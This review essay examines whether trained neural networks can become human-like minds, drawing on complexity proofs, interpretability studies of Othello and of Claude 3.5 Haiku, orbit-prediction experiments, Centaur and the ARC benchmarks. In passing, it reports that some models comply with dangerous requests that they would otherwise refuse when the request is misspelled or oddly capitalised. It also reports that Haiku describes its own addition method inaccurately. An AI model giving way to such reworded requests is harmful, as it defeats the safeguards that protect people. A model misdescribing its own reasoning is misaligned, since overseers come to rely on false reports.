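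Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step that treats x as a "situation" and y as a "behaviour". The argument starts with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method might learn very well from human behaviour and still fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns from every distribution, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

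The same proof would also apply to tasks that computers have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if the labels of ImageNet photographs replace human behaviour, so learning to classify ImageNet would be intractable too, yet AlexNet did it in 2012. Guerzhoy gives an even simpler example, telling bright images from dark ones by their average intensity.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that the standard theory of learning requires a method to succeed on even the hardest concept in a class. A proof of hardness then means that some concept in the class defeats the method, but that concept may not resemble anything people want to learn. Examples from cryptography are hard in a stronger sense because a randomly chosen concept will usually defeat the learner. However, nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles the output of a cipher.

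No learner could manage without structure in the data. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a table with one entry for every possible sequence of three tokens would need about 127 trillion entries, roughly four times the number of tokens DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. A learner that treated each sequence as unrelated to the others would never have enough text to learn from. Real methods have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns to others, and they work when that bias suits the data. For example, the bias of convolutional networks like AlexNet suits photographs. Guerzhoy argues that any repaired proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour, and would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like".

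One possible repair is that people can carry out algorithms, and if they can carry out any algorithm, human behaviour does include the hard cases. But people have little working memory and usually do long calculations on paper. If the training data include what they write down, the problem may become much easier, for the same reason that written steps help a transformer. Leaving out the written work can make the problem impossible, just as it is impossible to learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that has no bearing on whether cognition is learnable.

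Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, because the theorem holds for learning from arbitrary distributions but the claim about human minds does not follow from it. The low bar for success also counts against van Rooij and colleagues, who maintain that existing systems fail to meet it. A uniform guess at the next GPT-2 token is right on average once in 50,257 tries, so a model that is right even one time in ten beats chance by a factor of about 5,000. They could reply that short passages of text are simple situations and that the trouble starts with complex ones. But they would concede a lot by saying so, because the theorem describes how the required computation grows and sets no limit at any particular size. It is also unclear what result would count against their position, since they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough.

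The debate has changed little since. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. The same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem's conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without answering the objection. Radboud University publicised the article with a warning from van Rooij against using AI "as if it's a cheat code".

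Guerzhoy has since added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP, contrary to the usual belief, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reason to doubt that producing human-level minds is intractable by every method, but a weaker reason to expect learning from human data to succeed, because evolution took billions of years and did not use a record of human behaviour.

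Neither side has proved whether the actual distribution of human behaviour can be learned. Guerzhoy says its structure might be unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, but forecasts about technology rarely come with proofs, and people who expect scaling to work rely mostly on measurements.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

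Even if the weights exist and training could find them, the training objective must favor them. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a reason to think that next-token prediction does: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. For example, when a shop receipt lists prices followed by the word "total", the only reliable way to predict the next number is to add up the prices.

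The argument has a precise form. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in some context, and q for the model's. The expected cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part on the right is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second is the divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two match. In the previous section's example, the model gave "milk" a probability of 0.67, "water" 0.24 and "tea" 0.09. If people write "milk" half the time and "water" the other half, the expected loss is 0.908, made up of 0.693 of entropy, which training cannot reduce, and 0.215 of divergence, which it can.

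To bring the divergence to zero on all human text, a model would have to match the true probabilities in every context that occurs, including those where the next token depends on a sum, a proof or somebody's motives. Learning any ability that affects what people write would lower the loss, so meeting the training goal requires, in principle, learning almost everything that shows up in text.

The training loss rewards some of these abilities only very weakly. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a deduction, and that learning to make it lowers the loss on that token by 5, which raises the probability of the right token from 0.7% to nearly 100%. The average loss falls by only 0.0005. Now suppose that one token in 20 is a comma. Raising the model's probability for each comma from 50% to 50.5% lowers the average loss by about the same amount. A model could therefore come very close to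 the lowest possible loss without being able to make the deduction, and two models with nearly identical losses could differ in the abilities that people care about.

The deduction still affects training, since it would come up about 3.3 billion times in 33 trillion tokens. Once the model's probabilities for commas match the text, the slopes from the commas cancel out on average, while those from the failed deductions keep pushing in the same direction. Training therefore pushes a model towards rare abilities steadily but weakly, and how soon the model acquires them depends on its size, its data and how hard the ability is to find. Reinforcement learning changes the weighting, because when a checker rewards only the correct answer to a maths problem, the model gets no reward for getting the commas right.

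A model may also be unable to reach the lowest possible loss. A textbook writer might pick two large prime numbers, multiply them, and print the product followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which no known method does quickly on an ordinary computer when the primes are large enough. Perfect prediction can therefore require abilities the writer lacks. It also requires predicting human mistakes. If one receipt in a hundred has the wrong total, a perfect predictor gives wrong totals a combined probability of 1%.

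Even perfect prediction would establish only human-like performance on text, not that the model works as people do, because different procedures can produce the same output. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the list doesn't show which one was used. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find a related gap in the reasoning of scaling's defenders, who argue that a model that predicts unseen data well must have found the simplest account of it, and then assume that this account is a simulation of the world. In learning theory, "simple" refers to a technical property, such as the length of the shortest program that generates the data, and a model can have it without simulating anything. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out what they contain, which is the subject of the next section.

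### Which abilities, and when?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split the scaling hypothesis into a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that the loss falls along a predictable curve as computation grows. Measurements could easily refute it, but it would be of little interest if the loss were unconnected to abilities. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities appear unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this unfalsifiable as it stands, because its supporters rarely name the abilities beforehand or say when to expect them. Psychologists who describe human abilities as emergent are in a better position, because they start from abilities people are known to have and try to explain how those arise.

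Splitting the loss into entropy and divergence makes the problem worse. Nobody knows the true entropy of human text, so nobody knows how much divergence a given model has left. If a model can't do something, a defender of scaling can always say that the ability depends on reducing the remaining divergence and will appear at a lower loss. That may be true, but it is compatible with any result.

Developers could make the claim easier to refute. Before training a larger model, they could collect passages in which the next token depends on a particular deduction and publish a prediction of the loss on those tokens alone. An average over all text would then no longer hide a failure. The passages would still have to test the model's ability to make the deduction, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that anyone yet knows how to measure cognitive abilities in a machine. For example, a model could get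 a receipt's total right without adding the prices, because the same receipt appeared in its training data.

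## Do trained networks model the world, and do they work as people do?

A network that predicts well may have learned an internal model of whatever produced its data, as Sutskever argues, or it may rely on many shortcuts. Because the two kinds of network can behave identically, researchers try to tell them apart by looking inside, mostly with probes and interventions.

### Probes and interventions

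Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and wants to know whether the applicant's gender makes a difference. Asking the model doesn't help much, because developers train models to avoid sounding biased. Instead, the bank can run a few thousand applications through the model and save its activations, the numbers in the vector at some position and layer. It then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the applicant's gender from these activations, just as the spam filter predicts spam from word counts. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new applications, the activations contain information about the applicant's gender.

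A network's activations contain a lot of information besides the feature being probed for, so a probe with several layers might itself compute a feature such as gender from details that the network never combined. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they often fit the same probe to an untrained network to see how accurate it is without the network's training.

Even a perfect probe can't show that gender affected the decision, because the network may never use the information. To find out whether it does, the bank has to intervene by changing that information inside the network. It takes a woman's application, pushes the activations in the direction that the probe associates with men, keeps everything else the same, and runs the remaining layers. If the decision changes, the later layers respond to that part of the activations. A common type of intervention, activation patching,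 copies activations from a run on a different input. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, discusses a similar loan example in Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, and distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses. One weakness of interventions is that a large edit can put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

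### The board inside an Othello network

The classic experiment uses Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board in which a player places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the rules or a picture of the board, and had to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues left out of the training data all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the total, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

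They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best two-layer probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. For the intervention, they picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe predicted a different state for it. If the network was using this board state to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that could never arise in a legal game.

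Simple linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, which left a doubt about the more powerful probe. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text, raises the possibility that this probe had computed the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) resolved the doubt by changing the labels. The network encodes squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. With those labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Flipping a disc then required only adding one vector at each layer, with 0.10 mistakes per position.

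Later work extended the result to chess and to other versions of Othello. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. A probe fitted to one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe, so the network had not built two separate boards. Another variant scrambled the names of the squares. After a rotation, the two games' board directions had a similarity of 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions, so the network had learned the structure of the game regardless of the squares' names.

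The network's internal board doesn't explain everything it does, though. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often reached the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

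### Planning and arithmetic in a language model

A language model has no single board to look for, and its individual neurons typically respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The substitute has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by intervening in the original model.

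In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down, although the trace also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

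In response to another prompt, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end to look for a rhyme. Suppressing these features at the line break and adding one for "green" changed the final word, but the same edit at other positions had no effect.

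Anthropic describes two parallel paths that a model uses for addition. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and the other computes the last digit exactly (6 + 9 ends in 5). Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model outputs the school method of carrying the one. That explanation doesn't match what happens inside the network, and presumably comes from human explanations in the training data.

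These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Even in the successful cases, the traces capture a small part of the computation.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether planning at the line break is common in other models, using more than ten sizes of open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme far better than one at the start of the second line. On this evidence, all three models seemed to plan.

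Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui copied in the activations at the line break from a run with a different first line, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with that one. In Gemma-3-27B it did 63% of the time at the best layer, though with only five pairs of prompts the uncertainty range is 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the rate was close to zero. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the researchers patched the last word of the first line, so they apparently keep using that word as they write the second. They had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there. Llama is more than twice the size of Gemma, so scale alone doesn't produce this kind of planning.

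### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can apply its model of the world to a new task. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits well would have learned something more like Kepler's description or Newton's explanation.

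Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new systems extremely well. One step ahead, its squared error was about one six-thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

Next, they trained the same network further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this a simple calculation:

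F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to learn to predict the force. The transformer predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

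A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the positions alone don't determine the force on it. This could have made the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces from every test system, leaving only the change in distance to be worked out. Given the true masses, positions and velocities, a very simple method recovered Newton's law from the same data.

They got similar results in Othello. They assigned "yes" or "no" to boards at random, trained a network on 100 labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale from 0 to 1, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart, especially boards with the same legal moves.

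This is compatible with the interventions of Li and Nanda because the experiments measure different things. The interventions show that the network uses an internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, while Vafa and colleagues show that it doesn't readily use that representation to learn an arbitrary new rule from a few examples. The earlier training helped a lot when the rule was less arbitrary and there was more data. The pretrained transformer was 96% accurate at saying which colour had more discs, against 75% for one trained from scratch.

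Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to the use of classification. Vafa's network had to choose each coordinate from 7,000 bins. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are no more related than distant ones, and the loss penalises a near miss as heavily as a distant one. Even after 20 billion tokens, the network represented position imprecisely. A linear probe for position reached an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and the network needs accurate distances to compute gravity.

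Regression on the coordinates themselves avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried it and found it worse than classification, because small errors build up when the network feeds its predictions back in as inputs. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to tolerate errors in its inputs. Regression then beat classification at every amount of data they tested.

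The network still didn't find Newton's law. With the last 100 positions as input, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues cut the input to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. There is a simple reason to expect this. For a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

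The network can't reliably fit an ellipse from only two positions, so it needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

A transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's law from prediction alone, but in this case people who already knew the law had to choose the input that led to it. Minimising the loss favoured Kepler's ellipses, because the networks with long inputs, which learned the ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately. The ellipses are a correct model of these orbits, and nothing in the training data rewarded a more general one. A network also trained on falling apples and tides might be more likely to learn the force, though nobody has shown that here. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not intervene on their networks to show that they used the force or the ellipse.

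### The same picture from two different networks

Two networks can produce the same output but be organised very differently inside. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) with tiny networks that each draw a single picture, taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked from a set of random variations. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train others to draw the same images.

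The two networks produced nearly identical pictures, but changing single weights had very different effects. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, one weight could open and close the mouth while the rest still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the image in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network computes what should be one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They suspect that large models have the same defect, and that it makes them worse at generalising, at creative work and at learning new things.

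The demonstration doesn't establish much about large models, because a network trained on one skull gains nothing from being able to open the skull's mouth. Training on varied data can reward shared parts, as in *MetaOthello*, where one board served two games. In Bau's example, a model translating the Spanish word "gato" into Portuguese could simply copy it, because the word is the same in both languages. Halfway through the network, however, the activations decode to the English words "cat" and "feline", and sometimes to the Chinese word for cat. This suggests a shared concept of a cat, although decoding activations is a kind of probe and can't show that the network uses the concept.

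### Predicting what people will choose

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to compare a network with people. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. Then they trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict what each participant chose. The training was ordinary next-token classification, with the loss computed only on the participants' responses.

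In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Its activations predicted brain activity better than those of the original Llama.

Critics reply that none of this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested it on tasks where people have well-known limits. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could repeat 256. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond, too fast for any human nervous system. When researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with an instruction to give one particular answer, Centaur often still chose what people had chosen in the original experiment.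 This suggests it had learned patterns in the answers without needing to understand the task.

A predictor can do well using only such patterns. Suppose people in a gambling task repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A predictor that uses only this fact is right 80% of the time and has a loss of 0.50, against 0.69 for a coin flip. It does not explain why people repeat their choices, which could be habit, caution or a belief that the last option was better.

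Centaur is still useful to psychologists. It gives a rough idea of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so a theory that predicts much less well is missing something. Binz and colleagues used it this way to improve an existing theory of how people weigh expert ratings. But its success at prediction is weak evidence that it works as people do, and the digit test shows that it doesn't always behave as they do either.

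Comparing mechanisms requires the tools described at the start of this section, and the results so far are mixed. According to Bau, people can repeat a text either from its sound, without understanding it, or from its meaning, which may produce a paraphrase. Language models similarly have some attention heads that copy text word for word and others that copy its meaning, which will produce a translation if the surrounding page is in Japanese. But Haiku does not add 36 and 59 the way children learn to add on paper.

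### Are symbols still needed to explain the mind?

Many cognitive scientists have held that thought works by applying rules to symbols, much as algebra does. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument for this view in 1988. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system of symbols guarantees this because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule. A neural network might learn one sentence but not the other, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks were the wrong kind of model for the mind.

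In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks now show the abilities that were thought to require symbols. Large language models recombine familiar ideas in new ways, for example by writing a proof about prime numbers in the style of Shakespeare. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems, can teach it to pick up a new rule from a few examples. Networks trained this way sometimes match people's answers better than purely symbolic models do, because people apply rules imperfectly.

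Griffiths and colleagues still see a use for symbols. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. Addition, for example, is a problem, and carrying the one and Haiku's parallel paths are two procedures for solving it. They think logic and grammar describe the problems minds solve well, while networks may be closer to the procedures minds use.

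A neural network could have acquired an ordinary symbolic system in its weights, because the language, code and mathematics it learned from came from people who use symbols. Its success would then support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of the mind. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility, but expect the truth to lie between an ordinary symbolic system and something entirely different. They also list failures that don't look like rule-following. For example, some models refuse a dangerous request but comply when it contains misspellings or odd capital letters.

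In *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022), McClelland treated dependence on human symbols as something networks and people share. Formal reasoning is a cultural invention that people need years of schooling to learn, so networks would need similar teaching and practice in pursuing goals. McClelland suspected they would also need several new designs beyond the transformer. At the time, networks had trouble building an argument over a series of steps. Reasoning models have since become much better at this, and many are still transformers.

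Griffiths and colleagues make a good case against inferring symbols from behaviour, but the same reasoning counts against inferring human-like processes in a network from its human-like behaviour.

### Which kind of human-likeness is at stake?

The Othello, Dallas and couplet experiments show that internal models and intermediate steps can contribute to good performance. Centaur is evidence about how well a model can match people's choices, including their mistakes, which is a narrower goal than doing a task well. Repeating 256 digits is a failure only if the goal is to match people.

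The orbit experiments are mainly evidence about flexibility, because the network failed when it had to apply what it had learned to something new. Kumar and colleagues also make a prediction about flexibility, but they tested how networks are organised rather than how fast they learn. The meta-learning results are more encouraging, at least for tasks similar to those the network was trained on.

The strongest evidence about internal processes comes from work on how language models add numbers and repeat text. Some of it suggests that they work as people do, and some suggests that they don't. The Othello board is little evidence either way, since nobody compared it with what happens in a human player's brain. Griffiths and colleagues remove an old reason for thinking that networks and minds must work differently, but they don't show that the two work in the same way.

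## Do causation, novelty and long chains of steps defeat a system that fits patterns?

In 2019 and early 2020, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer asked 25 experts what they thought deep learning could not do. The experts, who worked in machine learning, other parts of computer science, psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and mathematics, named 40 limitations. Cremer set a human-like standard, a system that matches average adults on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant work.

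Cremer identified five questions on which optimists and pessimists pointed to the same issue and drew opposite conclusions, as they often did. These were whether networks form abstract concepts, whether their ability to generalise is a reason for optimism, whether they can learn models that explain causes, whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough, and whether a system has to learn by intervening in the world. Some optimists thought that all the basic ideas might already exist and that the only other thing needed was much more computation. One pessimist called the belief in continued progress "blind faith unsupported by facts".

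Cremer picked the experts for variety, so the study can't show how common each view was. Some of the 40 limitations, such as trouble forming grammatical sentences, were out of date within a few years. The five questions have lasted better, and critics still argue that fitting patterns can't reveal causes, that it fails on anything really new, and that its errors pile up over a long task.

### Causation

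Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 heart patients, some of whom took a certain drug.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 patients, 20% had a heart attack | 100 patients, 30% had a heart attack |
| Mildly ill | 100 patients, 2% had a heart attack | 400 patients, 4% had a heart attack |
| Everyone | 500 patients, 16.4% had a heart attack | 500 patients, 9.2% had a heart attack |

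A classifier trained on these records without the severity column would correctly predict more heart attacks among people who take the drug. But a doctor who stopped prescribing the drug because of that prediction would cause more heart attacks. The drug helps both groups, and it looks harmful only because doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates three levels of causal question, which are about seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. Seeing asks how likely a heart attack is among people who happen to take the drug. Doing asks how likely it would be if we gave the drug to everyone, which Pearl writes with a "do". With s for severity, and assuming that nothing else influenced who got the drug,

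P(attack | drug) = Σₛ P(attack | drug, s) · P(s | drug) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

P(attack | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(attack | drug, s) · P(s) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

The same calculation gives 17% if nobody takes the drug. More records of the same sort would make the 16.4% more precise without bringing it closer to 11%. If the records omit severity, they are as consistent with a harmful drug as with a helpful one, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still give no indication of what the drug does.

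Working out what would have happened otherwise is harder still. Say a patient took a drug and had a heart attack, and we want to know whether he would have had one without it. Even a perfect trial that found heart attack rates of 11% with the drug and 17% without it couldn't settle this. The drug might prevent heart attacks in six patients in every hundred and cause none, in which case he would have had his anyway. Or it could prevent them in 17 and cause them in 11 others, in which case the drug caused his.

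Darwiche builds on Pearl's work and contrasts fitted functions with models that a system can reason about. A function fitted to records might predict that an alarm will sound when there is a fire. Someone who knows that the alarm detects smoke can also work out that a guest with a cigarette may set it off, without having seen that happen. Pearl similarly contrasts a map with a list of turns. The list works until a road is closed, and no list of reasonable size could cover every possible closure.

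This objection is stronger than most because it applies at any scale. But it depends on the training data being like the hospital's records, and text often isn't. People write up drug trials, repair manuals and bug reports ("I changed this line and the crash stopped"). To predict the results in a trial report, a language model has to predict what happened when somebody did something. Text also explains mechanisms, including how smoke alarms work. A next-token predictor can therefore learn facts about the effects of actions, even though it only reads during training.

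If nobody has described an intervention, a network can't learn its effect by reading and has to predict it by reasoning from a mechanism. The Othello and orbit experiments in the previous section suggest that networks sometimes, but not always, learn a usable mechanism.

Agents can run their own experiments. The hospital records misled the classifier because doctors had chosen treatments using information that the records left out. An agent that chooses its own actions can base them only on what is in its context, and the context is on record. (A model trained to imitate doctors from their notes is in the same position as the classifier.)

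The best recent test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need when they first see the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness (the software around a model) that has the model write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves.

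OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games in this harness, compared with 13.33% in the official test. The procedure inflated the first score slightly by giving the model a second run, with more reasoning, on any game where it scored below 80 and keeping the better result. That can't explain such a large difference, and both tests used the same weights. In Darwiche's terms, a fitted function wrote a model and then reasoned with it.

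ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes something similar in a later model. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added programs to fight, to predict the patrols, and to compare its predictions with what happened.

So it is no longer plausible that a system trained to fit patterns cannot discover causes by experiment. But the games are an easy case because their rules are deterministic. Even Pearl's third level is simple there, since running the program again with "left" shows what would have happened if the player had gone left. The hospital can't rerun events this way. Its results vary by chance, the factor that matters may be unmeasured, and ethics limits the experiments.

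The games also provide little evidence about an objection that Yann LeCun raises in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika. LeCun argues that planning requires a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action. Most of the details in a video of a street are unpredictable, so he wants networks to predict an abstract description that leaves those details out, as the gas law leaves out individual molecules. ARC-AGI-3 supplies a clean grid with 16 colours, so a model can do well on it with little need to work out which details to ignore.

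### Novelty

The case that deep learning fails on new problems comes mainly from François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests. His textbook Deep Learning with Python describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which stops changing when training ends. The curve can interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples. Far from the examples, it has no data to guide its predictions, like the sum of tents two sections ago that predicted a blood pressure of zero for a 95-year-old. In Chollet's account, language models have memorised millions of small programs for processing text, and a prompt retrieves one of them. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo.

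Chollet also distinguishes two ways of forming abstractions. One groups things by how similar they are, as people do when they recognise a beetle. The other looks for exactly the same structure in different things, as programmers do when they replace two similar pieces of code with one. Networks are good at the first and, according to Chollet, have almost no ability to do the second. A few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length, but a network needs a great deal of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes mistakes, and has to be trained again to sort ten.

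The word "interpolate" is a weak point in the argument. An age of 95 is clearly outside a range of 20 to 80, but there is no agreed way to measure distance for text. Whenever a model solves a new problem, a critic can therefore say that the problem must have been close to something in the training data. Chollet did build a test that could prove him wrong. Cremer later recommended this kind of approach, with pessimists setting tasks that would change their minds and optimists trying to solve them.

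### The ARC tests

A task in the original test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, shows three or four pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and no task depends on acquired knowledge such as English.

For five years the results supported Chollet. Language models grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but their score on the test rose only from 0% to around 10%. Chollet expects readers of the textbook to score above 95%.

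The scores rose when systems began working on each puzzle during the test. Some adjusted their weights on the puzzle's own examples, and others searched through many candidate solutions. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 per task, and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. Chollet accepted this as the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. But he also objected that a system with enough computing power could try every possible solution, which would take no intelligence.

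ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that are harder to solve by brute force. People took five minutes on average, o3 did badly, and language models without reasoning scored roughly zero. The textbook predicts that solving it will take something beyond the methods of the time. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a top score of 24% in the 2025 competition. They single out the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. ARC Prize (2025) expected such loops to improve AI reasoning further in 2026.

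That was correct. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on hidden puzzles and that three other teams passed 85%. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so the winners did not rely on enormous spending. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several agents wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another inspected the results and revised the answers.

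The textbook recommends a similar approach, using deep learning to guide a search through possible programs, and Chollet expected interest in it to grow over the next 10 to 20 years. He was right that size alone would not be enough for a network with fixed weights that answers in one go, but he overestimated how much would have to be added. In Frieder's system, an ordinary open language model trained on next-token prediction writes the programs, and the rest is conventional software. Knowledge from the internet isn't always necessary either. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

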